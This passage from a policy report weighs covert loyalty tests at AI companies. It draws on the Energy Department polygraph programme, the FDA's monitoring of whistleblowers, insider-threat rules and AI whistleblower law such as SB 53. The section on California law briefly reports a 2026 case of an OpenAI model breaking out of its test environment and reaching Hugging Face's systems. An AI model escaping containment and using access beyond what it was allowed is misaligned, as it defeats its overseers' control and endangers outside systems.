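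The department's final rule, in 2006, restricted testing more than McSlarrow had proposed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department would test people only for specific reasons, such as when a counterintelligence evaluation suggested hidden foreign contacts, an incident needed investigating, or another agency required the test for an assignment. It also kept a smaller number of random tests. It estimated that it would test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007.

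The retreat is some evidence that mass screening was not worthwhile, but it is little evidence about staff losses, because the department cut the programme mainly over the council's findings on accuracy. McSlarrow took morale seriously, but he told senators that he could not say the programme had left the department with a workforce that wasn't up to the job.

### How many people left

The best official evidence on departures is an offhand remark by McSlarrow, who knew of "a couple of instances" in which people had chosen other work within the department's laboratories and plants to avoid the polygraph. He accepted that others had probably turned down jobs or left programmes without his knowing. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, home to Los Alamos and Sandia, had heard from many employees who questioned whether to continue national security work if they had to take the tests. Nobody at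 the hearing said how many people had left or refused.

A small loss of staff because of the polygraph would have been hard to detect. Suppose a laboratory with 7,000 employees normally loses 4 per cent of them each year, or 280 people. Chance would usually put the total between about 250 and 310. If the polygraph drove out 20 more, the annual figure would look normal. But if all 20 came from a group of 200 weapons designers, the laboratory would have lost a tenth of a group that takes many years to train. A manager could truthfully report that overall departures were steady while the programme did serious damage. To detect that damage, the department would have needed to compare tested and untested staff doing similar work, and to ask people why they were leaving.

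One Los Alamos employee gave Baker and Hamilton a far more dramatic figure, saying that the emphasis on punishment had driven away half of the laboratory's computing scientists in three years. Baker and Hamilton printed the comment without checking it. The three years also began before Lee's dismissal and the first polygraph tests, when software companies were hiring heavily. The figure does not show why computing staff left, though they plausibly left in larger numbers than weapons designers because they could easily find work elsewhere.

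There is more data on foreign scientists, although it mostly reflects the Lee affair. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Who has the last laugh?*, David Pines, a senior Los Alamos physicist, said that applications from Chinese researchers had dropped by more than 60 per cent since the espionage investigation began in 1995. Salon's *Secret costs* (2000) cited a New York Times report that fewer Asian and Asian-American scientists were applying for or accepting jobs at Los Alamos. Two Asian-American groups organised a boycott, and the three weapons laboratories offered to change their hiring and promotion practices if the groups ended it. *Investigation Finds No Bias Against Asians in U.S. Labs* (Glanz, 2001) reported that the department's inspector general had found no bias against Asian scientists, contrary to an earlier departmental study.

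Smaller losses followed in open research. In The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs*, Joe Thompson, a physicist who did unclassified work at Los Alamos, said that a foreign scientist had left his group because he no longer felt comfortable there. Thompson also had to withdraw a job offer to a researcher he had been trying to recruit for almost a year.

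Most of these scientists were unlikely to face a polygraph, because the department aimed the tests at people with access to its secrets. They stayed away or left after seeing how the government treated Lee and after it tightened the rules on foreigners. The Lee affair may therefore be a better guide than the polygraph programme to how a covert test affects people who never took it. If staff learned that an AI company had secretly tested an engineer and dismissed her, colleagues who had never been tested might also reconsider working there.

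However, foreign students rose from 16 to 19 per cent of total staff at the department's unclassified laboratories between 1996 and 2000, according to Hamre. These figures cover little more than a year after Lee's dismissal, so they would not show a later fall. Still, they suggest that the loss of Chinese applicants was concentrated at Los Alamos and perhaps the other weapons laboratories.

### What carries over to covert tests

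The department had to notify employees in writing before a polygraph and get their written consent. It recorded each session, limited the questions to security matters and could not note a refusal in an employee's personnel file. Critics objected that consent meant little if people could lose their work for refusing. But employees knew when and why the government was testing them, and they could argue about the method in public. A company cannot give these protections to an employee it is about to deceive, although it could announce the programme and let staff see the rules. If scientists resented having to prove their loyalty in open tests, engineers would probably resent secret tests more.

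The strongest argument for the polygraph doesn't apply to covert loyalty tests either. The polygraph's defenders relied largely on admissions about past conduct, such as unreported meetings with foreign officials. People make these admissions because an examiner questions them and they believe the machine will expose a lie. An actor who offers an engineer a bribe learns whether she takes it, but the company would have to ask her to find out whether a real recruiter contacted her last year.

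Staff at the weapons laboratories also had fewer alternative employers than AI researchers do. A weapons designer who resented the tests could not do the same work for a rival company, and one employee compared the field to a guild that takes a long time to build. AI researchers are more like the computing scientists at Los Alamos, because several competitors would hire them for very similar work. So although the evidence that weapons scientists resigned over the polygraph is weak, AI researchers might still leave after discovering a covert test.

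Other differences probably made the effects worse at the laboratories than they would be at a company. Los Alamos employees feared prison as well as dismissal, and they worked under pressure from the FBI, Congress and the press. Staff would have much less to fear from a company that used a reporting test and responded to failure with training. The company could still cause some of the same silence if it treated people who reported late as suspects.

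An AI developer could not normally copy the Energy Department's polygraph programme, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally prevents private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff, with exceptions for certain government contractors. The Act does not cover staged bribes, so a company might use them, though they are more deceptive, partly because the law rules out polygraphs.

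Hamre thought labs could trust scientists and still check on them if the checks were "transparent, unobtrusive, and selective". A covert test can be selective if the company limits it to the few people who can copy the weights, but it is unobtrusive only until somebody discovers it, and it is not transparent. An announced reporting test, with published rules on who may be tested and what happens afterwards, would come closest to his standard.

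## Whistleblowers under surveillance in government and the nuclear industry

Some employees at Los Alamos stopped reporting security lapses because they feared prison for their own mistakes. Whistleblowers run a different risk because they report wrongdoing by their employer, sometimes to outsiders. An employee who sends internal documents to a congressional office can look to a security team much like one who sends them to a competitor. A hunt for disloyal staff can therefore catch people using a legally protected channel, and colleagues who see this happen have a reason to keep quiet.

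### What predicts whistleblowing

Much of the research on whistleblowing asks people what they would do if they saw wrongdoing, because researchers are rarely present when somebody reports it. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to stated intentions than to actual whistleblowing.

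A company that surveyed its staff after introducing covert tests could therefore misjudge the damage. Engineers might say they had become less willing to report problems and then report them anyway. The company could also underestimate the damage, because correlations with rare events are small even when the effect is large. Suppose half of a company's 1,000 employees have heard about a covert test, and in the following year 50 people report wrongdoing, all from the half that hasn't heard. The correlation between knowing about the test and reporting would be only −0.23.

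In *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) noted that researchers had long worried that hypothetical choices and student samples do not predict real whistleblowing, but had offered little evidence, so he set out to test this. Until the question is settled, answers to "would you report this?" are best treated as a warning sign rather than a measure of how people would act.

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also studied retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or worse working conditions, and concluded that the circumstances of a case might predict it best. If they are right, good character gives an engineer little protection after she complains. Her safety would depend more on what her managers can find out about her and what the company lets them do with that information.

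### How the FDA watched five scientists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines and many medical devices. In 2007 scientists at its device centre began to complain that managers were letting unsafe devices onto the market, including some for detecting breast and colon cancer. They said they feared retaliation for writing unfavourable reviews. By early 2009 they had complained to Congress, to President-elect Obama's transition team, to the inspector general of the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), and to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers.

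Two official reviews from February 2014 describe what the FDA did next. The HHS Office of Inspector General wrote *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees*. Staff of the House Oversight and Senate Judiciary Committees prepared *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* for two Republicans, Representative Darrell Issa and Senator Charles Grassley.

Journalists had been obtaining internal FDA documents. In January 2009 the New York Times published details of a mammography device that the FDA was still reviewing, and the manufacturer complained. In March 2010 the newspaper described a pending application from General Electric to use CT scans for colon cancer screening, and quoted Robert Smith, a medical officer at the FDA's device centre. On 16 April, General Electric's lawyers asked for an investigation. Six days later, a contractor remotely installed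 monitoring software on Smith's government laptop.

The FDA had other grounds for suspecting Smith. An October 2009 audit had shown who opened one set of leaked files, and the HHS Office of Inspector General reports that only Smith had done so without a valid reason. Managers also believed he was secretly writing reports for his subordinates. Federal law restricts what FDA employees may reveal about companies' applications and makes some disclosures crimes.

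The software took a picture of Smith's screen every few seconds and recorded his keystrokes, including passwords. Contractors used a second program to copy his hard drive and any personal memory sticks attached to the computer. The program could also recover files that an employee had deleted from a memory stick before plugging it in. The contractors searched the screen images for a few terms that a manager had written on a single page: the word "colonography", application numbers beginning with K, and the names of colleagues whose reports Smith might have written.

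Because the software photographed whatever was on the screen, it captured legally protected messages, including emails to Congress, the Office of Special Counsel and personal lawyers. It also captured draft whistleblower complaints with editing notes in the margins. On 3 June a contractor sent the FDA's chief information officer an interim report based on two weeks of images. The contractor sorted people into "primary" and "secondary" subjects inside the agency, "ancillary" subjects outside it, and "media outlet" subjects. The ancillary subjects included a member of Congress and congressional staff.

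The FDA extended the monitoring to four of Smith's colleagues, partly because of the emails it had found. The inspector general's review refers to the scientists by number, not name, with Smith as the first.

| Scientist | Monitoring began | What happened to the scientist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 April 2010 | Placed on leave on 7 July 2010; appointment expired on 31 July |
| 2 | 24 May 2010 | Taken off duty with pay in May 2011; dismissed in October 2011 |
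| 3 | 30 June 2010 | Appointment not renewed in November 2010 |
| 4 | 30 June 2010 | Notice of removal in December 2010; temporary reappointment from February 2012 to September 2013 |
| 5 | 30 June 2010 | Still employed in February 2014 |

Some whistleblowers left before the monitoring ended and gave reasons other than the monitoring. Medical Xpress (2010) reported that at least three had left within a year, and that they said the FDA had terminated their contracts after they sent letters of complaint to Congress and others. One of them, Julian Nicholas, said nobody from the inspector general's office had ever interviewed him about his claims.

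### What the monitoring achieved

The FDA never proved who had given the documents to the newspapers. The device centre's director, Jeffrey Shuren, told congressional investigators that he could not recall finding proof that Smith had disclosed confidential information to the press. The House Oversight Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee criticised the FDA for trying to solve a past leak by watching what employees did next. A contractor explained the monitoring to the inspector general by saying that messages sent through personal web-based email leave very few traces on a computer afterwards.

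The monitoring turned up disclosures that the FDA regarded as breaches of its rules, but not the breaches that had started the inquiry. In a July 2010 email quoted in the inspector general's review, Shuren told the FDA's deputy commissioner that Smith had given a former FDA scientist confidential information about devices under review. In spring 2011 the device centre wrote to apologise to several companies because it had concluded that an employee had emailed their confidential information to outsiders the previous summer.

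The inspector general's office turned down the FDA's first request for an investigation in May 2010, saying there was no evidence of a crime and noting that the case involved whistleblower law. It took up a later request, but the Department of Justice declined to prosecute that November. The FDA continued its monitoring into October 2011.

Scientists sued the FDA in January 2012 over the monitoring, which was part of an investigation that began with a suspected leak of a few applications. That May, a contractor producing copies of the surveillance records put about 80,000 pages on a public website for six days, exposing far more than newspapers ever printed. The pages included companies' confidential documents and the scientists' messages to Congress and their lawyers.

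A company that ran covert loyalty tests would create a similar hazard, because it would hold records of who had accepted a fake bribe, what they had asked for and what they had complained about over coffee. A foreign intelligence service could use these records to choose targets and blackmail them. The company could reduce the risk by deleting the records soon after each test, but it would then have less evidence if an employee later disputed the result.

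The two reviews agree on many of the facts but disagree about how serious they were. The HHS Office of Inspector General thought the FDA's concern about leaks was reasonable and found no evidence that it had set out to capture messages to Congress. It criticised the FDA for having no policy on monitoring and for not asking lawyers beforehand whether such intrusive tools were legal. It also found no sign that managers had considered alternatives to computer monitoring. The committees' staff went further and called the surveillance unlawful to the extent that it monitored communications with Congress and the Office of Special Counsel.

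The disagreement was partly political. The Associated Press' *Republicans blast FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014) reports that House Democrats defended the surveillance at the hearing on the case and cited the inspector general's findings. But even the inspector general's milder review suggests that choosing an employee for surveillance could itself count as retaliation under federal whistleblower law, which covers any significant change in working conditions. Private companies work under different laws, but their employees may also see being chosen for surveillance as retaliation.

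In September 2013 the FDA adopted an interim policy that requires senior approval, legal advice, a written reason and a narrow scope before anyone monitors an employee. The HHS Office of Inspector General considered its recommendations met, but congressional staff thought the policy was insufficient because officials could still read protected messages with approval. They wanted the FDA to filter out such messages and make sure nobody could use them against the sender.

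### Why suspicion falls on people who complain

Stings on suspects are easier to justify than random tests, but people who complain openly are the easiest to suspect when something leaks, whether or not they leaked it. In the FDA case, Smith was a suspect partly because the New York Times had quoted his objections to a device.

Whistleblowers may also look like thieves, because someone preparing a complaint may copy documents, work late, talk to outsiders and quarrel with managers. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom one is a thief and 20 are preparing complaints. The thief shows these signs, as do half of the 20 and about 1 per cent of everyone else. The security team then has 21 suspects it might choose for a staged approach, and ten of them are whistleblowers, although whistleblowers make up only 2 per cent of the staff.

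A company still has reason to take the signs seriously, because somebody preparing a complaint can also break the law, and a thief can invent a complaint as cover. The company could ask a lawyer who does not report to the security team to check each proposed target for recent complaints before anyone contacts that person. The FDA had that information about Smith from the start. The day after the software went onto his laptop, the agency's criminal investigators warned that the person under suspicion was involved in continuing whistleblower matters and that the inspector general should handle the allegations.

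### Insider-threat programmes and their safeguards

In the same week that the FDA's monitoring ended, the government ordered a much larger effort to find disloyal staff. *Executive Order 13587* (Obama, 2011) required every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. The order followed Chelsea Manning's disclosures of classified documents to WikiLeaks. Under it, the programmes "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect.

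In November 2012 the White House added a national policy and minimum standards, which are reprinted with the order in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011). Agencies must monitor what staff do on classified networks and train employees to report suspicious colleagues. The senior official in charge must consult lawyers and civil liberties officials so that the programme respects whistleblower protections. Agencies are also supposed to tell monitored employees how the rules protect them from unnecessary monitoring, including retaliation against whistleblowers.

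Critics objected mainly to the policy's definition of an insider threat, which groups unauthorised disclosure of national security information with espionage and terrorism. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists* that agencies could now use spy-hunters and counterterrorism specialists against suspected leakers. The FBI (2014) listed leaks to the media as a category of threat in its training slides. Common Dreams (2016) reported complaints from other organisations that the programme did not distinguish people who want to fix problems from people who want to harm national security.

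Whistleblower law generally does not protect someone who gives classified documents to a newspaper, but it does protect someone who takes a complaint to an inspector general. The government's position is consistent on paper but hard to apply when an analyst sees only that an employee has copied 30 files. The analyst has to find out where the files went before knowing whether the law protects the employee, and by then has already detected the disclosure.

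The head of the FBI's insider-threat programme met the staff of Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy to explain how the FBI would handle this, and told them not to worry about whistleblowers' communications. According to Grassley's account in Techdirt's *FBI Abruptly Walks Out On Senate Briefing*, the official said that whistleblowers had to register to be protected and that the programme would then avoid them. The FBI's representatives left about ten minutes into the meeting without explaining further. *Intelligence security initiatives have chilling effect on federal whistleblowers, critics say* quotes Grassley as saying that registering whistleblowers would "clearly put a target on their backs".

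The public account of that meeting comes from the Senate's side, and the FBI may have meant something less alarming. But whistleblowers can't be exempted unless someone knows who they are. A lab would face the same problem if it promised never to run covert tests on people with open complaints, because the security team could work out who had complained from its list of exempt staff. Someone outside the team could keep the names instead and reject proposed targets without giving reasons, but a rejection would still be a clue unless that person also rejected some targets at random.

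Other agencies have tried to define insider threats in a way that excludes whistleblowers. The U.S. Navy tells its personnel that whistleblowing is not insider-threat activity and says it encourages people to report waste, fraud and abuse. It describes insider threats as people who set out to harm the country by damaging resources or by releasing classified information for personal gain. This definition is narrower than the one in the national policy, which also covers unintentional threats.

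However, motive is a poor way to separate the two groups. Miceli and Near estimated in 1997 that almost half of whistleblowers may hope to gain personally, and people report wrongdoing far more often when they stand to gain from doing so. An engineer who reports a safety problem partly because she wants her manager's job may still be right about the problem.

Later federal guidance kept the safeguards. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) also recommends that agencies include whistleblower protection officials in the working group that designs the programme. This is a suggestion for new programmes, not one of the 26 minimum standards that agencies must meet. The group should also include the inspector general's office, where federal employees can take complaints. An inspector general can speak up for whistleblowers there, but an employee might reasonably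 wonder how much the office shares with the people looking for insider threats.

Training has had a mixed reception. The Intercept's *Intelligence Chief Publishes New Training Guide to Teach Whistleblower Rights* (2016) quoted Michael German, a former FBI agent, who welcomed the material but thought intelligence staff also needed stronger leadership and stronger laws to protect them. The lawyers Radack and McClellan, in *Insider Threat Program Training and Trump’s War on Leaks*, later complained that the Trump administration had put the insider-threat task force at the centre of its campaign against leaks. They represent one side of the argument, but any employer faces the risk that managers who inherit a programme can change its purpose without changing its rules.

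### Whether reporting rose or fell

None of these critics or officials has offered a count of whistleblower reports before and after the programmes began, partly because of what the minimum standards require. Each agency's senior official must report annually on accomplishments, resources, risks, goals and obstacles, but not on how willing employees are to raise concerns. The National Insider Threat Task Force has assessed more than 97 departments and agencies on how fully they have implemented the standards, but an agency could do well in such an assessment while its staff gradually stopped raising concerns.

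A simple count would also be hard to interpret, because the number of reports depends on how much goes wrong as well as on how willing people are to report it. Suppose employees notice 50 problems in one year and report 60 per cent of them, then notice 75 the next year and report 40 per cent. There are 30 reports in both years, even though employees became much less likely to report a problem.

An employer could learn more by checking how many of the problems found by other means, such as audits, staff had already reported. If an audit finds 40 security or safety incidents and staff had already reported 28 of them, the reporting rate is 70 per cent. A fall to 40 per cent the next year would be hard to attribute to chance. This method misses problems that neither staff nor auditors notice, but it measures what people did rather than what they said they would do. A lab planning covert tests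 could first collect a year of these figures as a baseline.

### How the nuclear regulator checks for silence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, treats unwillingness to speak up as a safety problem in itself. It calls a workplace a "chilled work environment" when employees believe that managers suppress or discourage safety concerns. Mistaken beliefs matter too, because someone who wrongly expects to lose her job for speaking up is as likely to keep quiet as someone who is right.

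Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ask workers in interviews whether they would raise a concern with their managers or with the commission, and whether they know of anyone who suffered for doing so. They can compare the answers with the plant's own records of problems and with complaints that workers have brought to the commission. If they conclude that workers in a department are afraid to raise concerns, the commission can send the plant's owner a formal letter asking how it will repair the damage. The commission can do this without first proving that a manager retaliated against a particular person, although retaliation also breaks its rules.

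Workers who are afraid of their managers may not be frank with an inspector either, especially if colleagues can see who goes into the interview. Interviews are still closer to what a lab needs than an assessment of paperwork. An outsider could ask small groups of engineers whether they would tell security about a stranger who had offered them money, including one they had already met twice. Asking before and after the company announced covert tests would show whether any team's answers had changed. As with any survey of intentions, the answers might change more than behaviour did.

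The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is responsible for security as well as safety. The National Insider Threat Task Force names it as one of four bodies that set security rules for contractors with government clearances. Nuclear plants also screen people before letting them into sensitive areas. Employers must therefore both look for dangerous insiders and keep everyone else willing to report problems, and the regulator can object if they neglect either duty.

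### Strict security without silence

That combination of duties shows that regulators think an organisation can manage both, but it does not show how often organisations succeed. The Los Alamos employee gave more direct evidence, recalling a surge in reports of security violations before officials began to go after the people making them. The laboratory was already guarding nuclear weapons secrets then. This is one person's memory, but it suggests that staff can tolerate tight security as long as reporting does not lead to punishment.

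Whenever the FDA scientists logged on, they had to click past a notice with the words "there is no right of privacy in this system". They still used those computers to write to Congress and draft complaints, perhaps because they had stopped reading the notice or assumed that nobody would look. They were also unusually determined, since they had been complaining for about three years by the time the monitoring software was installed. The general warning may have had more effect on colleagues with milder doubts, whom neither review set out to study.

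Catching leakers could also encourage people to complain through official channels instead, if those channels produce results. The FDA scientists had tried several of them before the monitoring began, and federal investigators dismissed their claims of misconduct in 2010. Someone who saw this would have little reason to think an official complaint was worth the risk, with or without surveillance.

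## How a staged approach can resemble a whistleblower's contact

An employee whose complaints through official channels have failed may welcome contact from an outsider who takes the problem seriously. A foreign recruiter can exploit that by hiding whom he works for and fitting his story to her beliefs. RAND suggests that he can offer an employee who thinks her company is too secretive a way to make it more open, or offer someone worried about the pace of AI a way to slow it down.

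RAND argues that pretending to be someone else makes recruitment easier and safer for a spy than most people assume. An employee who believes his story may think she is doing the right thing, so he may not need money or threats to overcome her loyalty. If she reports him, she can describe only the person he pretended to be, so her report may not expose him.

A company testing how its safety researchers would respond to such a recruiter would have to imitate one. Its actor would pose as someone a worried researcher might want to talk to, such as a journalist, a campaigner or a government investigator. Real people in these roles also contact employees of AI developers, who sometimes have a legal right to tell an investigator what they know.

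### A researcher who answers an investigator

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer tests new models for dangerous abilities. She believes the company cut short the tests on a model it is about to release, and her manager has brushed off her complaint. An actor working for the company's security team then messages her on an encrypted app. He says he investigates AI companies for the California Attorney General and asks for the test results, and she sends them.

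The employee failed a yield test because she gave confidential documents to a stranger posing as an investigator. If he had been a real investigator, however, California law would probably have forbidden the company to punish her. Her mistake was sending the documents without checking who he was, which the company could deal with in an hour's training. The test can't separate this mistake from her willingness to tell the state about a danger, which the company has no right to penalise.

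The best argument for this kind of test is that a foreign service might have obtained the same documents in the same way. Carelessness about a stranger's identity is a weakness even in someone with good motives, and a spy who has won her trust over the test results can then ask for something worse.

But the test would mostly catch people who had already tried to raise their concerns properly. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, a campaign post, cites figures from the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme showing that three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the problem inside their organisations. These recipients are a select group, since the regulator pays only for information that leads to a successful case. If AI researchers behave similarly, the company would already have complaints on file from many of those who answered a fake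 investigator.

### Genuine contacts that look like tests

Once staff know that an investigator may be an actor, they have a reason to distrust real investigators. Some genuine contacts already look suspicious. For example, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, worked with Coventry University to invite staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer a survey about what stops them from speaking up. AIWI recommends that they use a personal device and a private network, and offers confidential interviews that they can book under an email alias.

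To confirm that respondents work at a lab, AIWI asks about details that only an insider would know. It promises on its survey page that it collects no metadata, but says further down that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. There are innocent reasons for all of this, because staff who criticise their employer need protection from it and a survey needs to exclude impostors. Still, an engineer who had just been trained on foreign recruiters would be wary of a stranger who asks about internal details and wants to talk off the company's network. A spy or a security team could copy the invitation almost word for word.

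Suppose that ten genuine outsiders and four foreign recruiters contact a company's safety researchers each year with similar stories. Each message then has a 71 per cent chance of being genuine. If the security team adds 12 staged messages, the chance falls to 38 per cent. Fake bribes also make any given bribe less likely to be real, but that is useful, because nobody is worse off when an engineer ignores a real bribe. When a researcher ignores a real investigator, the authorities may not hear about a danger until it has caused harm.

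An employee can often find out whether a contact is genuine. If she looks up the public number of the Attorney General's office or the newspaper and asks for the person by name, she can expose an impostor, whether an actor in a staged test or a spy. Companies could teach this check without deceiving anyone. It works less well when the contact claims to be a campaigner or a former employee of another lab, who may have no office to ring.

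Reporting tests create a different conflict. Companies have good reason to ask staff to report every approach, but a researcher who reports a genuine investigator alerts the company to the investigation and gives up her anonymity. If she keeps quiet and the investigator turns out to be an actor, she fails the test. A company can resolve this by exempting contacts with officials, lawyers and elected representatives from the duty to report. A recruiter who knows about the exemption can then pose as an official, so it becomes more important for staff to check identities themselves.

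### What the company learns about dissent

To fit a story to each target, the security team must first find out what that person believes. It might look at which open letters she has signed, what she has written on internal message boards and what she has complained about to her manager. The company would have a profile of her opinions before the actor sent any messages.

A security team that uses a tailored story would invite staff to confide in it. A sympathetic actor might also learn which executives an employee distrusts, which colleagues agree with her, and whether she wrote one of the anonymous complaints the company has received. While looking for a leak, the FDA monitored its scientists and captured their messages to Congress.

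The company would acquire this record even if the employee did nothing wrong. The researcher might refuse to send the man any documents but spend an hour telling him why she thinks the release is reckless. She passes the test, and the company now knows she is likely to object in public. It may never use the information, but if it passes her over for promotion the next year, neither she nor a court could easily tell whether the conversation played a part.

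Some of this harm could be avoided if an outside firm ran the approaches and told the company only how many people handed something over, without names or notes. The count would help the company measure its workforce or improve its training, but not catch an insider. The firm would still have to build profiles of employees, and an employee who later discovered the test would have only the company's word that the firm had not shared them.

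### Limiting the tests to cash for weights

A company could avoid most of these problems by restricting its actors to plainly illegal offers, such as cash for the model weights. Nobody has to sell the weights to report a danger, and no genuine investigator would offer to buy them, so an employee who took the money could hardly claim to be a whistleblower. If the company also announced the restriction, staff would know that a person asking about safety problems did not work for the security team.

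This does protect whistleblowers, and a company that insists on yield tests would do well to adopt it. The company would still need to tell its actors not to ask for opinions or record any they hear. With this approach, though, the tests would not measure how staff respond to the kind of approach that RAND expects a skilled recruiter to make. Ideology motivated some offenders in the study of stolen US defence material, and someone who would never sell a secret might still share it for a cause.

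The story used in a loyalty test could make a large difference to the result. Suppose that 5 of a company's 1,000 employees would accept cash for their credentials, while 40 would hand them over to someone who promised to use them to stop a dangerous release. If the company offers cash to 60 employees picked at random, there is about a 74 per cent chance that all of them refuse. If it could try the safety story on 60 employees without anyone suspecting a test, that chance would be only about 9 per cent. The company would probably conclude from the cash offers that its staff were very unlikely to give up their credentials.

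Real approaches may also involve no offer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a woman with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She was a former executive at one of Nvidia's customers. Huang acknowledged an affair, and Nvidia's board began an inquiry into reports that a foreign service had targeted him. If the officials are right, the service relied on a personal relationship with the head of the company, which a test that offered engineers cash would not have covered.

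Announcing the restriction would also help recruiters. They would learn that an approach that doesn't involve money can't be a test, and staff would have less reason to be suspicious of such an approach. A foreign service that might have tried a bribe could pose as a campaigner instead. The restriction therefore weakens deterrence against tailored approaches as well as leaving them unmeasured, although staff who check identities would still catch some.

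One possible compromise is to use the sympathetic story but score only a request that no whistleblower would need to grant. The fake investigator might ask for the test results, ignore whether the researcher sent them, and then ask for her password so that he could check them himself. Sending a password to a stranger is a serious lapse whatever the motive, and the company could fairly require training for it. But only researchers who cared enough about safety to answer the first message would receive the second, so the others would not be tested. The approach would also make staff wary of real investigators, and the fake investigator would still hear the researcher's complaints.

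A less deceptive option is to tell staff that an exercise in a particular week will include a false investigator, then count how many people check his identity. The warning would make them more careful, so the result would overstate their everyday caution. It would still show whether they know how to check, and nobody would later discover that a confidant had been an actor.

### How staff at AI developers raise concerns

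The harm a fake investigator would do depends partly on how much staff trust the real channels for raising a concern. Several disputes at AI developers have given staff reason to doubt those channels. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the dispute.

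In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that sweeping confidentiality terms kept them from speaking out. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them much, because those laws cover reports of illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They wanted companies to set up a verifiably anonymous process for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

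A covert test could undermine such a process even if its written rules stayed the same. Confidentiality agreements make it risky for staff to speak to outsiders. If a company had once tested its staff with a fake regulator, staff might also doubt that whoever answered an anonymous line was independent.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. If OpenAI had instead said that she had failed a secret loyalty test, the reason would have been even harder for colleagues to check, because the company would have designed the test, hired the actor and kept the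 only record.

Developers offer different official channels for staff to raise concerns. *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) contains companies' answers to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. One company listed only its human resources department and direct disclosure to a regulator or other legal authority. Another also listed members of its board, its chief compliance or risk officer, its legal department and an independent third party. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they do not show whether staff use the channels.

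Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises OpenAI's policy for being general and offering few specific guarantees. The policy's reporting channels run through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute. Anthropic had not yet released its own policy when the article appeared. AIWI has urged all AI companies to publish theirs and rates how open they are, but it stresses that the ratings don't measure how well the systems work.

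There is little firm evidence about how staff see internal whistleblowing systems. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* describes interviews with current and former insiders, which suggest that many employees do not know, understand or trust their company's process. One interviewee was poorly informed about the procedures and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected subtle, indirect consequences for using official channels, rather than dismissal. The post gives no figures for how common these views are, and it is part of a campaign to change the systems. People who agree to such interviews may also be unusually dissatisfied.

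*AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (University of Manchester, 2026) describes in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, chipmaking and research organisations. The engineers could readily identify ethical risks, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. Their answers suggest that staff find it hard to raise concerns even without loyalty tests, so a lab that introduced covert tests might be starting from a low level of trust.

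### What the law protects in December 2026

Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for their staff. The section forbids employers to retaliate against California workers who report a breach of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company. It does not cover reports of serious dangers that break no law.

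Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

California partly filled the gap in 2025 with SB 53, a law on frontier AI. The law protects all employees who report breaches of its requirements, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The institute considers this definition ambiguous. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities would probably qualify, but an engineer who overheard her results at lunch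 might not.

The danger also has to involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali's team. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out that the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says late amendments narrowed the group that the law covers and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, also think the protections are inadequate as written, but argue that the state could improve them through its interpretation of the law.

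SB 53 forbids retaliation and bars developers from adopting or enforcing any rule, policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making these disclosures. That ban would have strengthened the position of the people who signed the 2024 letter. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal process for reporting such risks, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*. An actor who coaxed an employee into admitting she had used this process would defeat its purpose. SB 53 preserves the older protection in section 1102.5 for employees the new law does not cover, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

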